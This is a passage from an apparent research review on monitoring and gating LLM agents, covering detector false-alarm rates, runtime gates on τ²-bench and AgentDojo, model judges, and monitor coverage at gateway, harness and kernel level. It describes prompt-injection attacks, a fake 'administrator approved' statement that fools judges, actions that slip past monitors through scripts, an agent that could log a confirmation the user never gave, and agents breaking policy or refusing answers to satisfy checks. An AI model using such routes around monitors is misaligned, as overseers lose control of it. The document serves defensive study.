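Other kinds of detector also raise mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Abbasi and colleagues trained a detector on agents' tool use, and it flagged 77% of attacked runs and 19% of the others. They calculate that only 1 alarm in 250 would be true if 1 run in 1,000 were attacked. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) tested a model trained to recognise planted instructions, and the model almost always scored inputs containing them higher than harmless ones. When 1 input in 10 contained a planted instruction, 89.3% of the model's alarms were true, compared with 7.0%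 when 1 in 1,000 did.

Published tests rarely show how a monitor's results change with the share of attacks. In the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues reviewed, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the mixed test sets, and none varied that share. The proportion of alarms that are true also depends on how many of the harmless runs resemble attacks. With attacks in 2% of runs, that proportion ranged from 3.9% to 11.7% for Abbasi and colleagues' own detector.

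### Harms with no structural trace

The rules did worst on R-Judge, where they flagged unsafe records only slightly more often than safe ones. Most of its unsafe records involve private information, false claims or bad advice. An agent that emails someone the correct dose of a medicine makes the same tool call as an agent that emails a dangerous dose. Both runs produce one event for sending data, so by Ferrando's condition no monitor that receives only these events can distinguish them. Recording times and approvals wouldn't help. The monitor would need the text of the email and some way to judge it, which in practice is often a model judge.

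About 29% of the STAC attacks also depend on what a text means. The rules can flag these attacks only by flagging the act of sending, so they would flag a harmless message too.

Other misses occurred simply because no generic rule covered the action. In one R-Judge record, an agent gives a dog-walker permanent access to a smart lock without the owner's consent. The action appears as a clear event, but no generic rule applies to it, and "grant" is even on the keyword list as a sign of approval. A specific rule against granting permanent access without consent did flag the record. Most of the 136 STAC attacks that the generic rules missed also ended in actions outside the five classes, such as changing a spam filter or a calendar entry.

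### Right answers from the wrong procedure

Formal rules can also check runs that involve no attack. Suppose two agents give the same correct answer to a question about a program's code, but one searched the code and read the relevant file first, while the other answered from memory. A test that checks only the answer would pass both, although the second agent would have been wrong if the code had changed.

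Elkoussy and Perez (2026) built *AgentLTL* to detect this difference. It checks a trace against a set of temporal rules, such as "search before answering", and gives each rule a weight. The compliance score is

$$C=1-\frac{\text{total weight of the broken rules}}{\text{total weight of all rules}}.$$

If three rules have weights 4, 3 and 1, and a run breaks only the second, its score is $1-3/8=0.625$. Scoring uses no model judge, so the same trace always gets the same score.

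The test covered seven models and twelve kinds of procedure, with 360 runs per model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the correct answer in 94.4% of runs but scored only 0.735 for compliance, while Qwen3-Next-80B scored 0.874 for compliance but was correct in only 43.3% of runs. DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost most of its points on order, and passed only 15.3% of the checks on the full sequence of calls.

This may exaggerate the problem. The tools were simple arithmetic functions with no memory of earlier calls, so a model could often call them in a different order and get the same results. As with the Java rules, a monitor can correctly detect violations of a rule that matters little. In a hospital, by contrast, an agent that recommends a drug before checking for contraindications has made a serious mistake even if the drug turns out to be safe.

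A second experiment checked whether every file path, name and number in an answer appeared in some tool result. Three models answered questions about where functions and classes are defined in 16 Python projects. With ordinary instructions, the largest model answered correctly but broke this rule in 49.7% of runs, and it never gave a correct answer that satisfied the rule. When Elkoussy and Perez told the models to use only retrieved evidence, most of the improvement for the two larger models came from refusals to answer, which satisfy the rule automatically because they contain nothing to check.

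They also compared the rule with a model judge that read the whole trace. The two agreed on 77.6% of traces, but they would have agreed on about 75% by chance, because both classified most answers as unsupported.

Model judges can check properties that are hard to write as temporal rules, such as whether an agent described an airline's refund policy correctly. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) used GPT-5 to judge three models on τ-bench. Depending on the model and task area, the judge found violations in 27% to 78% of the runs that the benchmark counted as successes. The researchers reviewed all 131 of these flagged runs in the airline tasks and confirmed violations in about 95% of them. Their review shows that the judge raised few false alarms, but not how many violations it missed.

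The high percentages also include trivial violations. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) reports at least one procedural violation in 48 of 58 runs with a perfect score on τ²-bench. A very common violation across all the runs was messaging the user and calling a tool in the same step. The instructions forbade this, but it often makes no difference to the outcome.

### What a replay leaves out

A replay can't show how an agent would respond to being blocked, because the recorded run continues after an alarm. In AgentDojo, the first alarm came before the final harmful call in 1,012 of the 1,931 successful attacks and at that call in 342, while the other 577 raised no alarm. A gate would not necessarily have prevented all the attacks in the first two groups, because an early alarm may concern a harmless action that the user wanted, and an agent blocked at that point might ask the user, give up or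 try another tool. The effect of false alarms is also uncertain, since nobody reran the 36 flagged harmless runs to see whether the agent could still finish its task after being blocked.

Elkoussy and Perez ran agents with their rules switched on, and the effect depended on what the monitor did after a violation. In one version, the monitor blocked the call and sent the agent a warning, but allowed the call if the agent immediately repeated it unchanged. Average compliance rose for five of the seven models. In the other version, the monitor ended the run after repeated violations of the same rule, and compliance fell for three of the seven. Under the same rules, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's compliance was 0.596 without blocking, 0.867 in the first version and 0.530 in the second.

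They also warn that ending a run mid-transaction can leave a system in an inconsistent state. The experiment couldn't measure this risk because its arithmetic tools have no lasting effects.

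## Experiments with monitors that can block a live agent

Experiments with live agents can show how an agent responds when a gate blocks it, which a replay can't. The agent proposes a tool call, and the gate checks the call before it takes effect. If the gate allows the call, the harness executes it and returns the result. If the gate refuses, the agent gets an error message, usually with a reason, and plans again. The new plan may be better or worse, so blocking can make an agent more or less useful.

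### Four handwritten gates for an airline

*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) tested gates on the airline tasks of τ²-bench. The airline's policy restricts cancellations, but its cancellation tool doesn't enforce these restrictions, so an agent can cancel a ticket against the policy and the tool reports success. With gpt-4o-mini, a cheap model, 78% of failures left the database in an incorrect state without any tool returning an error.

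The four gates are short Python functions that read the proposed call and the database. One blocks cancellations that break the rules on fares, timing, insurance and flights already taken. The others check baggage changes, block changes to the number of passengers, and require the agent to read a record before writing to it.

With the gates, gpt-4o-mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0% over 50 tasks with five runs each, and the share of tasks it solved in all five runs rose from 8% to 26%. In a repetition with 15 new runs per task, its success rate rose from 30.8% to 43.1%. The benchmark scores the final state of the database, so an agent that makes a forbidden cancellation has usually already failed. If a gate blocks the cancellation, the agent gets another chance. Most of the gain therefore came from the 26 tasks in which a gate blocked something, where success rose from 13.8% to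 33.1%. A stronger model, gpt-5.2, improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, but nobody has repeated that test.

In one task, the user gives false information to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. With the gates, agents solved this task in all 16 runs, compared with at most one in 16 without them. The cancellation gate checks the database, so the false information doesn't affect the result.

Blocking didn't always help. In another task, the agent repeatedly received the same refusal and failed all five runs. In the retail tasks, the tools already reject many forbidden calls, so gates add little. The success rate on eight of these tasks fell from 62.5% to 57.8% with gates. The drop could be chance, but a bug in a gate also blocked some corrected calls.

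The gates also differed in accuracy. When Reddy and colleagues compared blocked calls with the benchmark's reference solutions, all 161 of the cancellation gate's blocks were right, but 40 of the baggage gate's 42 were wrong. They attribute almost all of the gain to the cancellation gate, but the evidence is mixed. Removing it from a set of five gates lowered success by only 2 points, although removing any of the others raised it. Some of the gain may also come from the reasons given in the error messages, from which the agent can learn what to do differently.

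If one of these gates crashes, the harness lets the call through. This avoids false blocks in a benchmark, but it would be a bad choice for a gate that protects a real database.

### Checking a call while the model writes it

Handwritten Python gates become hard to manage when rules depend on long histories. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, which has its own language for such rules. One rule for a shop lets the agent look up an order only if it has already identified the user by email and that user owns the order. To check this, Agent-C needs the earlier calls, their results and the current contents of the database.

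Agent-C translates the rule $\Psi$ and the trace $\tau$ into first-order logic. For a proposed call $c$, a solver then checks whether

$$[\![\tau c]\!]\wedge[\![\Psi]\!]$$

can be true, which means that some continuation of the run would still satisfy the rule. If none would, Agent-C refuses the call. In the terms used for runtime monitors, it refuses a call exactly when the verdict would be "false".

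For models whose token probabilities are available, the check is part of text generation:

1. The model writes the name of a tool.
2. It writes the arguments one at a time. If an argument has the wrong type, Agent-C discards only that argument and the model writes it again.
3. Once the call is complete, Agent-C reads the necessary database values and runs the solver.
4. If the solver finds no compliant continuation, Agent-C goes back to the point before the tool name and makes the rejected version less likely. The model then writes another call.
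5. After a fixed number of failed attempts, Agent-C adds an error message to the history, so that the model can take it into account.

Companies that sell access to closed models don't reveal all the token probabilities, so with these models Agent-C has to discard the whole call and prompt the model again. It still enforces the same rules, but uses more tokens.

Kamath and colleagues compared Agent-C with two other guards. DynaGuard is a model judge that reads the policy in English. AgentSpec is a rule language in which each rule has a trigger, a condition and an action, such as "when the agent is about to delete a record, if nobody has approved it, refuse". These are the results for τ-bench's 115 retail tasks:

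| Model | Guard | Followed the rules | Followed the rules and solved the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | none | 37.7% | 25.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | none | 93.0% | 76.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Agent-C | 100% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5 | none | 91.9% | 71.0% |
| GPT-5 | Agent-C | 100% | 73.6% |

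The 100% means that the agents followed the rules Kamath and colleagues wrote. Agent-C lets through only calls that the solver has accepted, so a lower score would have indicated a bug. The increases in solved tasks are more informative, because a gate that refused everything would also score 100%.

The comparison with AgentSpec is less convincing. Kamath and colleagues translated the policy into both languages themselves, and they note that AgentSpec's rules can't refer to the tools' state. So AgentSpec's lower score may come from the translation or the language rather than the enforcement. On the airline tasks, Qwen3-32B did slightly better with AgentSpec (38.7%) than with Agent-C (35.8%).

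For rules that require the user's confirmation, Kamath and colleagues added a tool called `action_confirmed`, which records the confirmation in the trace. The agent calls this tool itself, so it could apparently satisfy such a rule by recording a confirmation the user never gave.

Agent-C also accepts rules about the future, such as "after opening a file, close it". It can't block the agent from opening the file, because the agent may still close it later. If the agent tries to finish while the file is open, Agent-C ends the run with an error status. The proof that complete runs follow the rules covers only runs that end without this status. This limit is consistent with Ray's proof that a gate can't guarantee an eventual confirmation.

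### Turning a written policy into a gate

Writing formal rules takes time and expertise, so an obvious option is to have a language model write them. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) reports that rules a language model wrote for AgentSpec had a precision of about 96% and a recall of 71% on embodied agents such as robots. About 4% of the rules' alarms were false, and the rules missed 29% of the cases they should have caught.

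NOMOS uses a language model to turn a company's written policy into a gate, which then runs without a language model. For each clause, the model can only choose tools and a condition from a fixed list that people have prepared. It does this five times, and NOMOS keeps only the rules that win a majority vote.

Each rule is either a prohibition, which blocks a call while its condition holds, or a precondition, which blocks the call until its condition holds. When information is missing, a prohibition lets the call through and a precondition blocks it. The gate takes its facts only from tool results and the user's messages, so an agent can't satisfy a rule by claiming to have permission.

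NOMOS then checks the rules with static analysis. For example, the retail policy tells the agent to authenticate the user at the start of a conversation. The language model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two tools that perform authentication, so the agent could never use any tool. The check looks up which tools can make a rule's condition true and removes them from the list of tools that the rule blocks.

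Similar checks find several other defects. One rule required confirmation for eight tools that only read or calculate, so an agent would have needed confirmation to check a flight's status. Other rules used an argument that the tool didn't have, or a condition that nothing in the system could make true. These checks only compare names in the tool descriptions and two small tables, so they don't need a solver or a language model. Without them, NOMOS would have produced 14 airline rules in one test, eight of which could not work.

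A rule can pass all these checks and still have the wrong meaning. A telecom policy required the agent to check that a bill is overdue before requesting payment. The language model turned this into a ban on requesting payment while a bill is overdue, which is when the agent should request it. Yu and colleagues caught this by replaying the rule over successful runs recorded without a gate, where it would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests. The replay did not catch a milder mistake in the airline rules, where the policy forbids changing basic economy flights but allows cabin upgrades, and the compiled rule blocked both. The checks also examine each rule separately, so they can miss two rules that block each other's tools.

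On τ²-bench, Yu and colleagues counted violations among the calls that changed data, using a separate set of handwritten rules:

| Tasks | Gate | Calls that changed data | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | none | 353 | 234 (66.3%) |
| Airline | NOMOS | 116 | 3 (2.6%) |
| Retail | none | 611 | 188 (30.8%) |
| Retail | NOMOS | 582 | 40 (6.9%) |

Scoring the gate with separate rules is a better test than scoring it with its own. The result still depends on how one reads the policy. If the policy lets a single "yes" from the user cover several announced changes, the airline violation rate without a gate is only 36.8%.

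On the airline tasks, the gated agent made a third as many changes as the ungated agent but solved more tasks, 47.6% compared with 39.2%. The difference in success rate could be due to chance, but the improvement in solving a task every time, over two, three or four runs, was statistically significant. On the retail tasks, the success rate fell slightly with the gate, from 52.4% to 50.2%, which could also be due to chance.

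### Formal gate or model judge?

Yu and colleagues also built a model judge based on PolicyGuard, an earlier system, and gave it the same 250 airline runs. This judge reads the whole conversation before each call that would change data.

| | NOMOS gate | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Model calls by the guard | 0 | 347 |
| Average length of a run | 21.3 s | 37.1 s |
| Average success | 47.6% | 47.2% |
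| Tasks solved in all five runs | 32.0% | 38.0% |

The gate took about 3 microseconds per decision. Neither difference in success was significant, but this doesn't prove that the gate and the judge are equally good. For tasks solved in all five runs, the 95% confidence interval for the difference ranges from 6 points in favour of the gate to 18 points in favour of the judge. With a local model as the judge, the agent solved 16% of tasks in all five runs, significantly fewer than with the gate.

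A separate audit gives some idea of how a judge goes wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 assessed 159 calls against the same clauses as the handwritten rules and disagreed with them on 77:

- In 30 cases, the judge got a fact wrong. For example, it treated bookings made 23 hours earlier as too old for a 24-hour cancellation window.
- In 43, the policy could be read in two ways, usually about what counts as a confirmation.
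- In three, the handwritten rules had missed a violation.
- One case remained unresolved.

A few lines of code can reliably compare 23 hours with 24. But most of the disagreements came from ambiguity in the policy, and writing a formal rule resolves that ambiguity only by choosing one interpretation.

Formal gates also have trouble when legitimate work resembles an attack. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, the NOMOS gate reduced successful attacks from 46.5% of runs to zero. But in 8 of the 288 attacked runs, the agent followed the planted instruction and sent money to someone the user had paid before. The gate's rule allowed these payments, as Kekatos and colleagues' payee rule would have.

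Success on harmless tasks fell much more in AgentDojo's Slack tests. A stricter rule, which allowed the agent to write only to targets the user had named, reduced the attacks that got through from 15 of 105 runs to none, but it also reduced success on harmless tasks from 57.1% to 14.3%. Many of these tasks require the agent to read a message to find out whom to contact.

### How many good actions must a judge block?

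Rules such as the ban on emailing personal data to strangers still depend on a model judge. The judge typically gives each proposed call a risk score, and the gate blocks calls that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more violations but also blocks more acceptable calls.

Ray describes the best possible trade-off with a standard result from statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma. Let $\beta$ be the share of violations that the gate may miss. The smallest possible share of acceptable calls that it must block is

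$$\mathrm{roc}(\beta)=\min\{P(\text{block}\mid\text{acceptable}) : P(\text{allow}\mid\text{violation})\le\beta\}.$$

No combination of judges can outperform a gate that uses the same information to block the calls whose evidence is most typical of violations compared with acceptable calls.

More information can help a judge that uses it. In 123 pairs of identical calls, Ray changed only whether the instruction came from the user or from a tool's output. Without the instruction's source, no judge could score above chance (50%). With it, a 7-billion-parameter judge scored 96.7% and a 3-billion-parameter judge scored 56.1%.

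Small error rates also add up over a run. If a run has 20 steps, 10% of them propose a violation, and the judge misses 5% of violations independently, the chance of at least one miss is

$$1-(1-0.1\times0.05)^{20}\approx 9.5\%.$$

Ray tested 23 judges on 132 AgentDojo instructions, 35 of which were attack goals. With a target of missing at most 5% of violations, the calibration method blocked every instruction for every judge, because there were too few violations to support a less strict threshold. With a 10% target, Gemma-2-9B missed about 1% of violations but blocked 78% of acceptable instructions. The judges saw each instruction without the surrounding conversation, so a judge with more context might do better.

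Attackers can also influence a judge through the text it reads. When Ray added a short statement that an administrator had already approved the action, the miss rate at a fixed threshold rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges. This attack does not work on a spending limit, because the gate reads only the amount and the recipient.

### Why error rates can change once the gate is on

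Ray proves that you generally can't predict from recordings made without a gate how safe an agent will be with the gate, or how much useful work it will lose. Two agents can behave identically without the gate, and the judge can make the same errors on both, but they may react differently once the gate blocks an unapproved deletion. One might stop, while the other looks for another way to delete the record.

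The change can also be for the better. NOMOS's confirmation rule would have refused 5 of the 6 bookings in recordings of successful airline runs, but in live runs the agent could respond to a refusal by asking for confirmation, and overall success went up.

Systems that predict violations face the same difficulty, because the probabilities they use may change once the monitor starts to intervene. Ray describes ProbGuard as using a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current one. Suppose that an agent in the "unapproved" state moves to approval with probability 0.4, moves to deletion with probability 0.1, and otherwise stays where it is. The chance of an eventual unapproved deletion is then $0.1/(0.1+0.4)=20\%$. A monitor can use this prediction to warn before the agent proposes the deletion.

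To measure the effect of blocking, Ray ran an agent on 949 combinations of AgentDojo tasks and attacks, with and without a judge:

| Judge | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0% | 45 (4.7%) | 25.4% |
| 7 billion parameters | 12% | 30 (3.2%) | 24.3% |
| 3 billion parameters | 78% | 4 (0.4%) | 18.0% |

The smaller judge prevented most attacks by blocking most calls. In the office tasks, where no attack succeeded even without a gate, it blocked 85% of calls and reduced task success from 26.4% to 16.3%. The larger judge's reduction in attacks was not statistically significant. It also used a higher threshold, so the table doesn't show which model is the better judge.

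Ray repeated the 389 combinations from the three groups of tasks in which attacks had worked, and compared the outcomes pair by pair. With the smaller judge, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and five succeeded only with it. With the larger judge, 29 succeeded only without the gate and 22 only with it. Ray concludes that blocking sometimes leads an agent into an attack it would otherwise have avoided.

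This is plausible, but some of these cases may be random variation. On the same 389 combinations, the agent without a gate fell for 45 attacks in the first experiment and 38 in the second. Comparing two sets of runs without a gate, combination by combination, would have shown how many outcomes change by chance.

### The same fifty airline tasks

The tests of Agent-C, NOMOS and the four handwritten gates all used the airline tasks of τ-bench or its successor, which has 50 such tasks, so the three sets of results are not independent. Language models play the customers in these tasks, and real customers may react differently to being asked for another confirmation.

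The measured gain depends heavily on the choice of tasks. Reddy and colleagues found a gain of 30 points on eight tasks selected for the kind of failure their gates prevent, compared with 12.4 points on all 50. They looked for a second benchmark with permissive tools, precise rules and tasks that tempt agents to break those rules, but found none that met all their conditions.

The researchers also chose the rules and often the attacks. Reddy and colleagues wrote their gates from the policy and tested them on the same set of tasks, so repeating the experiment produced new runs but covered no new tasks. Kamath and colleagues designed the 17 attack tasks for each of their two domains. AgentDojo has no written policy, so Yu and colleagues wrote one for each group of tasks. They revised the banking policy after one of its clauses blocked harmless work, but didn't look at the attacked runs when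 revising it. An attacker might well find ways past these gates that the designers didn't consider.

Rules can also be missing. The retail policy requires refunds to go to the original payment method or a gift card, but NOMOS produced no rule for this, so its gate let other refunds through. The handwritten rules for counting violations also missed some of these refunds, along with exchanges of an item for itself. Yu and colleagues added rules for both only after the audit, which raised the measured violation rate with the gate from 3.3% to 6.9%. Kamath and colleagues had written the refund rule for Agent-C, and their gate blocked a refund to the wrong account that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had attempted when running without the gate.

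## Measurements of which agent actions a monitor sees

A gate can't block an action it never receives. In the experiments with live gates, the agents acted mostly through tool calls that the gate intercepted, but an agent that can run shell commands has many other ways to act. *Coverage* is the share of an agent's actions that a monitor can observe, and it depends mainly on where the monitor is placed.

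### One file read, three records

The three main places for a monitor are a gateway, the harness and the kernel. A *gateway* is a server between the harness and the servers that run its tools, and it handles the tool calls that the harness sends through it. A monitor inside the harness checks calls as the harness dispatches them. The *kernel* is the core of the operating system. Programs have to ask it to open a file, start a process or connect to a network, and each such request is a *system call*.

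Toyoda, Leung and U (2026), in *guardscope*, compare what a monitor receives in each place when an agent reads the file `/data/r.txt`:

| Position | What the monitor receives |
|---|---|
| Gateway | A request with the tool name `read_file`, the argument `/data/r.txt` and the network headers |
| Harness | The tool name, the argument and the turn of the conversation in which the model made the call |
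| Kernel | The system call `openat` on `/data/r.txt`, the process that made it and that process's parent |

The first two records are easy to interpret, but the kernel's record doesn't include the tool, the conversation or the contents of the file. A kernel monitor also receives similar records from unrelated programs on the same machine.

But if the agent reads the file with a script, the gateway receives nothing and the harness receives only the command that starts the script, though the kernel still records the read. The shell tool's description in the harness used in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) includes a warning that the harness doesn't track which files a command has changed. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs, and more than 45% of the agents'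 2 million tool calls were shell commands. These developers are early adopters, so the share may differ for other users.

A monitor that watches only the shell can miss files read or edited with the harness's built-in tools, which don't go through the shell. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore had to record events from both the shell and the harness in *Overeager Coding Agents*, which tested whether agents do more than the user asked for.

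### Fifteen paths and eight designs

To compare the positions systematically, Toyoda and colleagues listed 15 *action paths*, which are routes by which a model's decision can take effect. They range from a function that runs in the harness's memory to a network connection or a task handed to another agent. Toyoda and colleagues also described eight designs based on existing products, and worked out what each design does with an action on each path. The design can check the action, or something outside the monitor, such as a network block, can prevent it. Otherwise the action takes effect unchecked. For some paths, the answer depends on how the system is set up. Counting the entries in their table gives:

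| Design | Checked | Prevented | Depends on setup | Unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Gateway | 1 | 0 | 3 | 11 |
| Gateway, direct network access blocked | 1 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| The same, with local tool servers also behind the gateway | 3 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Harness permissions | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Harness permissions and gateway | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Policy engine inside the harness | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
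| Kernel | 13 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Five of the 15 paths bypass every gateway and harness design. A kernel monitor can check four of them, and whether it can check the fifth depends on its *hooks*, the points in the kernel where the monitor receives events. Only one of the 15 paths is always invisible to a kernel monitor, a function that works purely in the harness's memory, and the harness can check that one.

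Most of the products that Toyoda and colleagues classified use designs with narrow coverage. Gateways are the largest group, and the only kernel-level policy tool they classified is ActPlane, a research system.

The counts can't be read as shares of an agent's actions, because agents use some paths much more often than others. The list of 15 paths may also be incomplete. Toyoda and colleagues developed it by discussing proposals with two AI models until they agreed, which is a reasonable way to find candidates but doesn't prove that there are no others.

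Some of the table's entries are also debatable. It counts a subprocess as checked when harness permissions check the command that starts it, although that check may reveal nothing about what the subprocess does. This overstates the permissions' coverage. On the other hand, the table treats a harness's built-in file tools as a path that its own permissions miss, but Qu and colleagues recorded calls to these tools from the harnesses' event streams, so a permission check in the right place could presumably cover them.

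The row for harness permissions combined with a gateway also seems wrong. It counts two paths as unchecked even though a gateway alone can check them in some setups, and adding harness permissions shouldn't remove any of the gateway's checks.

### What happened to 15 test actions

Toyoda and colleagues then tested all eight designs with real software. They replayed 15 actions through Pi, an agent harness, without a language model, so every run contained the same actions. A separate sensor in the kernel recorded what took effect, and their program compared this record with the monitor's log. If the sensor recorded an action and the log contained no decision about it, the action counted as unchecked. If the log listed an action as blocked, the program confirmed that the sensor had not recorded it.

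Each run started only after the monitor had blocked a test action that its policy forbade. Without this step, a monitor that was still starting up would appear to have poor coverage.

Seven of the 15 actions were tool calls. The other eight wrote files, started processes, used the network directly or accessed credentials. The results for two of the designs were almost mirror images:

| Monitor | Tool calls checked (of 7) | Other actions checked (of 8) | Unchecked in total |
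|---|---|---|---|
| Harness permissions and gateway | 7 | 0 | 8 |
| ActPlane in the kernel | 0 | 7 | 8 |

ActPlane allowed six of the seven actions it checked and blocked one. It had no hook for the eighth action outside the tool calls, a network operation. Going by these results, the two monitors together would have checked 14 of the 15 actions, but Toyoda and colleagues didn't test that combination.

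Toyoda and colleagues describe the runs as confirming their design analysis, but for the kernel the runs confirm it only partly. According to the analysis, a kernel monitor can check tool calls, but ActPlane checked none. The 13 paths in the table are therefore the most that a monitor with all the necessary hooks could cover, and an actual product may cover far fewer. ActPlane also failed to load on two of the three kernel versions they tried.

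The 15 actions cover only four of the 15 paths, so the results for the other 11 are based on the design analysis. A second harness gave the same counts as Pi for the plain gateway, which suggests that this result isn't specific to one harness, but most designs ran only on Pi.

Also, "checked" means only that the action passed a point where the monitor could make a decision. A gateway that allowed every call would get the same coverage score as one with a perfect policy. A harness that checks five paths may make better decisions than a kernel tool that checks 13.

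### A checked call can change before it runs

The machine may run something different from the tool call that a monitor receives. A shell command passes through a wrapper, a shell and the operating system before it reaches its target program, and each step can alter the text. For example, `console.log("test")` can arrive as `console.log(test)`, which prints the value of the variable `test` instead of the word "test".

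*Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens, using 47,828 shell calls that Claude Code and Codex had made on Windows for six developers at one company. To replay the calls safely, the researchers replaced the program that would normally execute each command with one that only reported what it received.

In Claude Code's Bash tool, 12.0% of the 7,491 calls containing code, escape sequences or long text had changed in transit. Of the calls that had lost backslashes and had already run, 80.7% ran without a reported error. Across all 47,828 calls from both agents, about 2.5% had changed. On Linux, by contrast, Yang and colleagues found no changes in more than 160,000 commands that the harness passed to the shell as an argument.

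A gate in the harness can approve a harmless command, and the machine can then run a different one. A kernel monitor receives events from the command that ran, but those events don't show whether the model wrote it.

### Linking the model's text to system calls

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses eBPF extensions in the Linux kernel to record two streams of events. One contains the text that an agent exchanges with its language model, which AgentSight reads from the encryption library after decryption. The other contains system events, such as opening a file or starting a process.

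AgentSight links the two streams in three ways:

1. It follows which process started which, so it can trace a script's actions back to the agent.
2. It looks for events that happen shortly after a response from the model, within 100 to 500 milliseconds.
3. It searches the system calls for file names, web addresses and commands from the model's response.

A second language model then reads the combined trace and assesses whether the agent's actions fit its task. This model runs separately from the agent, so AgentSight can detect a problem but doesn't block any actions.

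In one test, an agent was supposed to build a C program, but a web page contained hidden instructions to send a system file to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37, and the second model correctly identified an attack. In two other tests, AgentSight found an agent that kept repeating a failed search and a team of six agents blocking each other's work. These three examples show that the method can work, but they don't measure how often it misses problems or raises false alarms.

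Running AgentSight made three programming tasks 2.9% slower on average, with individual results between 0.4% and 4.9%. Each task ran only three times with AgentSight and three times without it, and an agent's speed varies from run to run, so some of the difference could be chance.

A monitor can link an event to the wrong request. If an agent starts a long job and then asks the model an unrelated question, an event from the job may fall within the time window after the new response. The process tree still shows that the event came from the agent, but not which request caused it.

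### Kernel rules written by the agent

*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead has an agent translate instructions into rules that the kernel enforces. One example is the instruction "run tests before committing". The kernel can't identify the command that runs a project's tests, but an agent that has read the project can. For a Go project, the agent can write a rule that names `go test` as the test command. If the agent or any program it starts tries to commit code, ActPlane stops that process unless the tests have passed since the last change to a source file. This rule has the same form as approve-before-delete, with a passing test as the approval. ActPlane also reports why it stopped the process, so the agent can run the tests and try again.

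Other rules track where information flows. When a process reads a file of secret keys, ActPlane gives it a label, which spreads to the files it writes and the processes it starts. A rule can then stop any process with this label from connecting to an outside server. The label only shows that information *may* have flowed from the secret file. Because a process never loses its labels, ActPlane may keep blocking harmless connections long after the read.

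Rules that someone loads before the agent starts are fixed, and the agent can only add restrictions to them. The rules it adds help it avoid mistakes, but they do not protect against an agent that tries to break them.

Zheng and colleagues took 38 rules from real projects and had an agent produce two traces that complied with each rule and three that broke it, either through a direct tool call or inside a script or another file. A live agent then continued from each trace for up to five steps. A violation counted as resolved if the monitor intervened and the agent then complied.

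| Monitor | Violations resolved (of 114) | Compliant traces wrongly disrupted (of 76) | Correct outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model judge on tool calls | 44 | 28 | 48.4% |
| Text patterns on tool calls | 38 | 28 | 45.3% |
| FIDES, which tracks data between tool calls | 41 | 24 | 48.9% |
| ActPlane without explanations | 27 | 1 | 53.7% |
| ActPlane | 86 | 18 | 75.8% |

ActPlane detected 77.2% of the violations, while the monitors that only receive tool calls detected 34% to 40%. Almost all of its advantage came from indirect violations, which happen inside scripts and other files. All the monitors detected direct violations about equally well. Two thirds of the violations in the test were indirect, so the advantage would be smaller for an agent that mostly uses tools directly.

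The explanations mattered just as much. Without them, ActPlane still detected 75.4% of the violations but resolved only 27, fewer than any monitor at the tool level. An agent that gets a bare refusal from the operating system often can't work out what it did wrong. This comparison may exaggerate the effect of explanations, because most clauses in ActPlane's rules only send the agent a message and presumably do nothing without it. That could also explain why the number of wrongly disrupted traces fell from 18 to 1.

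A second experiment used 361 workplace tasks designed to lead to unsafe actions. Before each run, an agent wrote rules based on the task's description. Without ActPlane, 106 tasks ended unsafely, and ActPlane prevented 78 of these outcomes (74%). It also intervened in 16% of the tasks that had been safe without it. The descriptions often named the files or commands involved, which made suitable rules easier to write. The rule writer would not have this information about an attack hidden in a web page that the agent reads later.

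In the 28 unsafe outcomes that remained, the harm was in a message, in the contents of a file, or inside a separate service where ActPlane had no hooks. Better hooks could fix only the outcomes involving a separate service.

ActPlane's overhead was 1.9% when replaying an agent's tool actions with 32 active rules, and 6.5% when compiling the Linux kernel. With 100 rules, it stayed below 8.4%. No rule fired during these measurements, so they don't include the time an agent spends responding to a refusal.

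### Why one monitor rarely has both coverage and meaning

Moving a monitor closer to the kernel lets it record more actions, but each record contains less information about the action's purpose. In one of Qu and colleagues' tests, a user asks an agent to tidy up a folder that contains a temporary file and the only copy of some production credentials. Deleting either file produces the same kind of system call. A monitor needs the user's request and information about what the files are for to determine that only deleting the temporary file is acceptable.

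*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for controlling agents, rates the kernel as the hardest monitoring position to bypass. However, it does not allow vendors to claim compliance with kernel monitoring alone, because a kernel monitor has no access to the user's request or the session history.

Zheng and colleagues found 1,361 rules for agents in instruction files from 64 software projects. About 45% of the rules concerned events that a kernel monitor could check, such as running a command or writing to a folder. Another 38% depended on the contents of files, and 17% on things like the agent's reasoning or writing style. About three quarters of the rules that involved system actions or file contents also required knowledge of the project or the current task.

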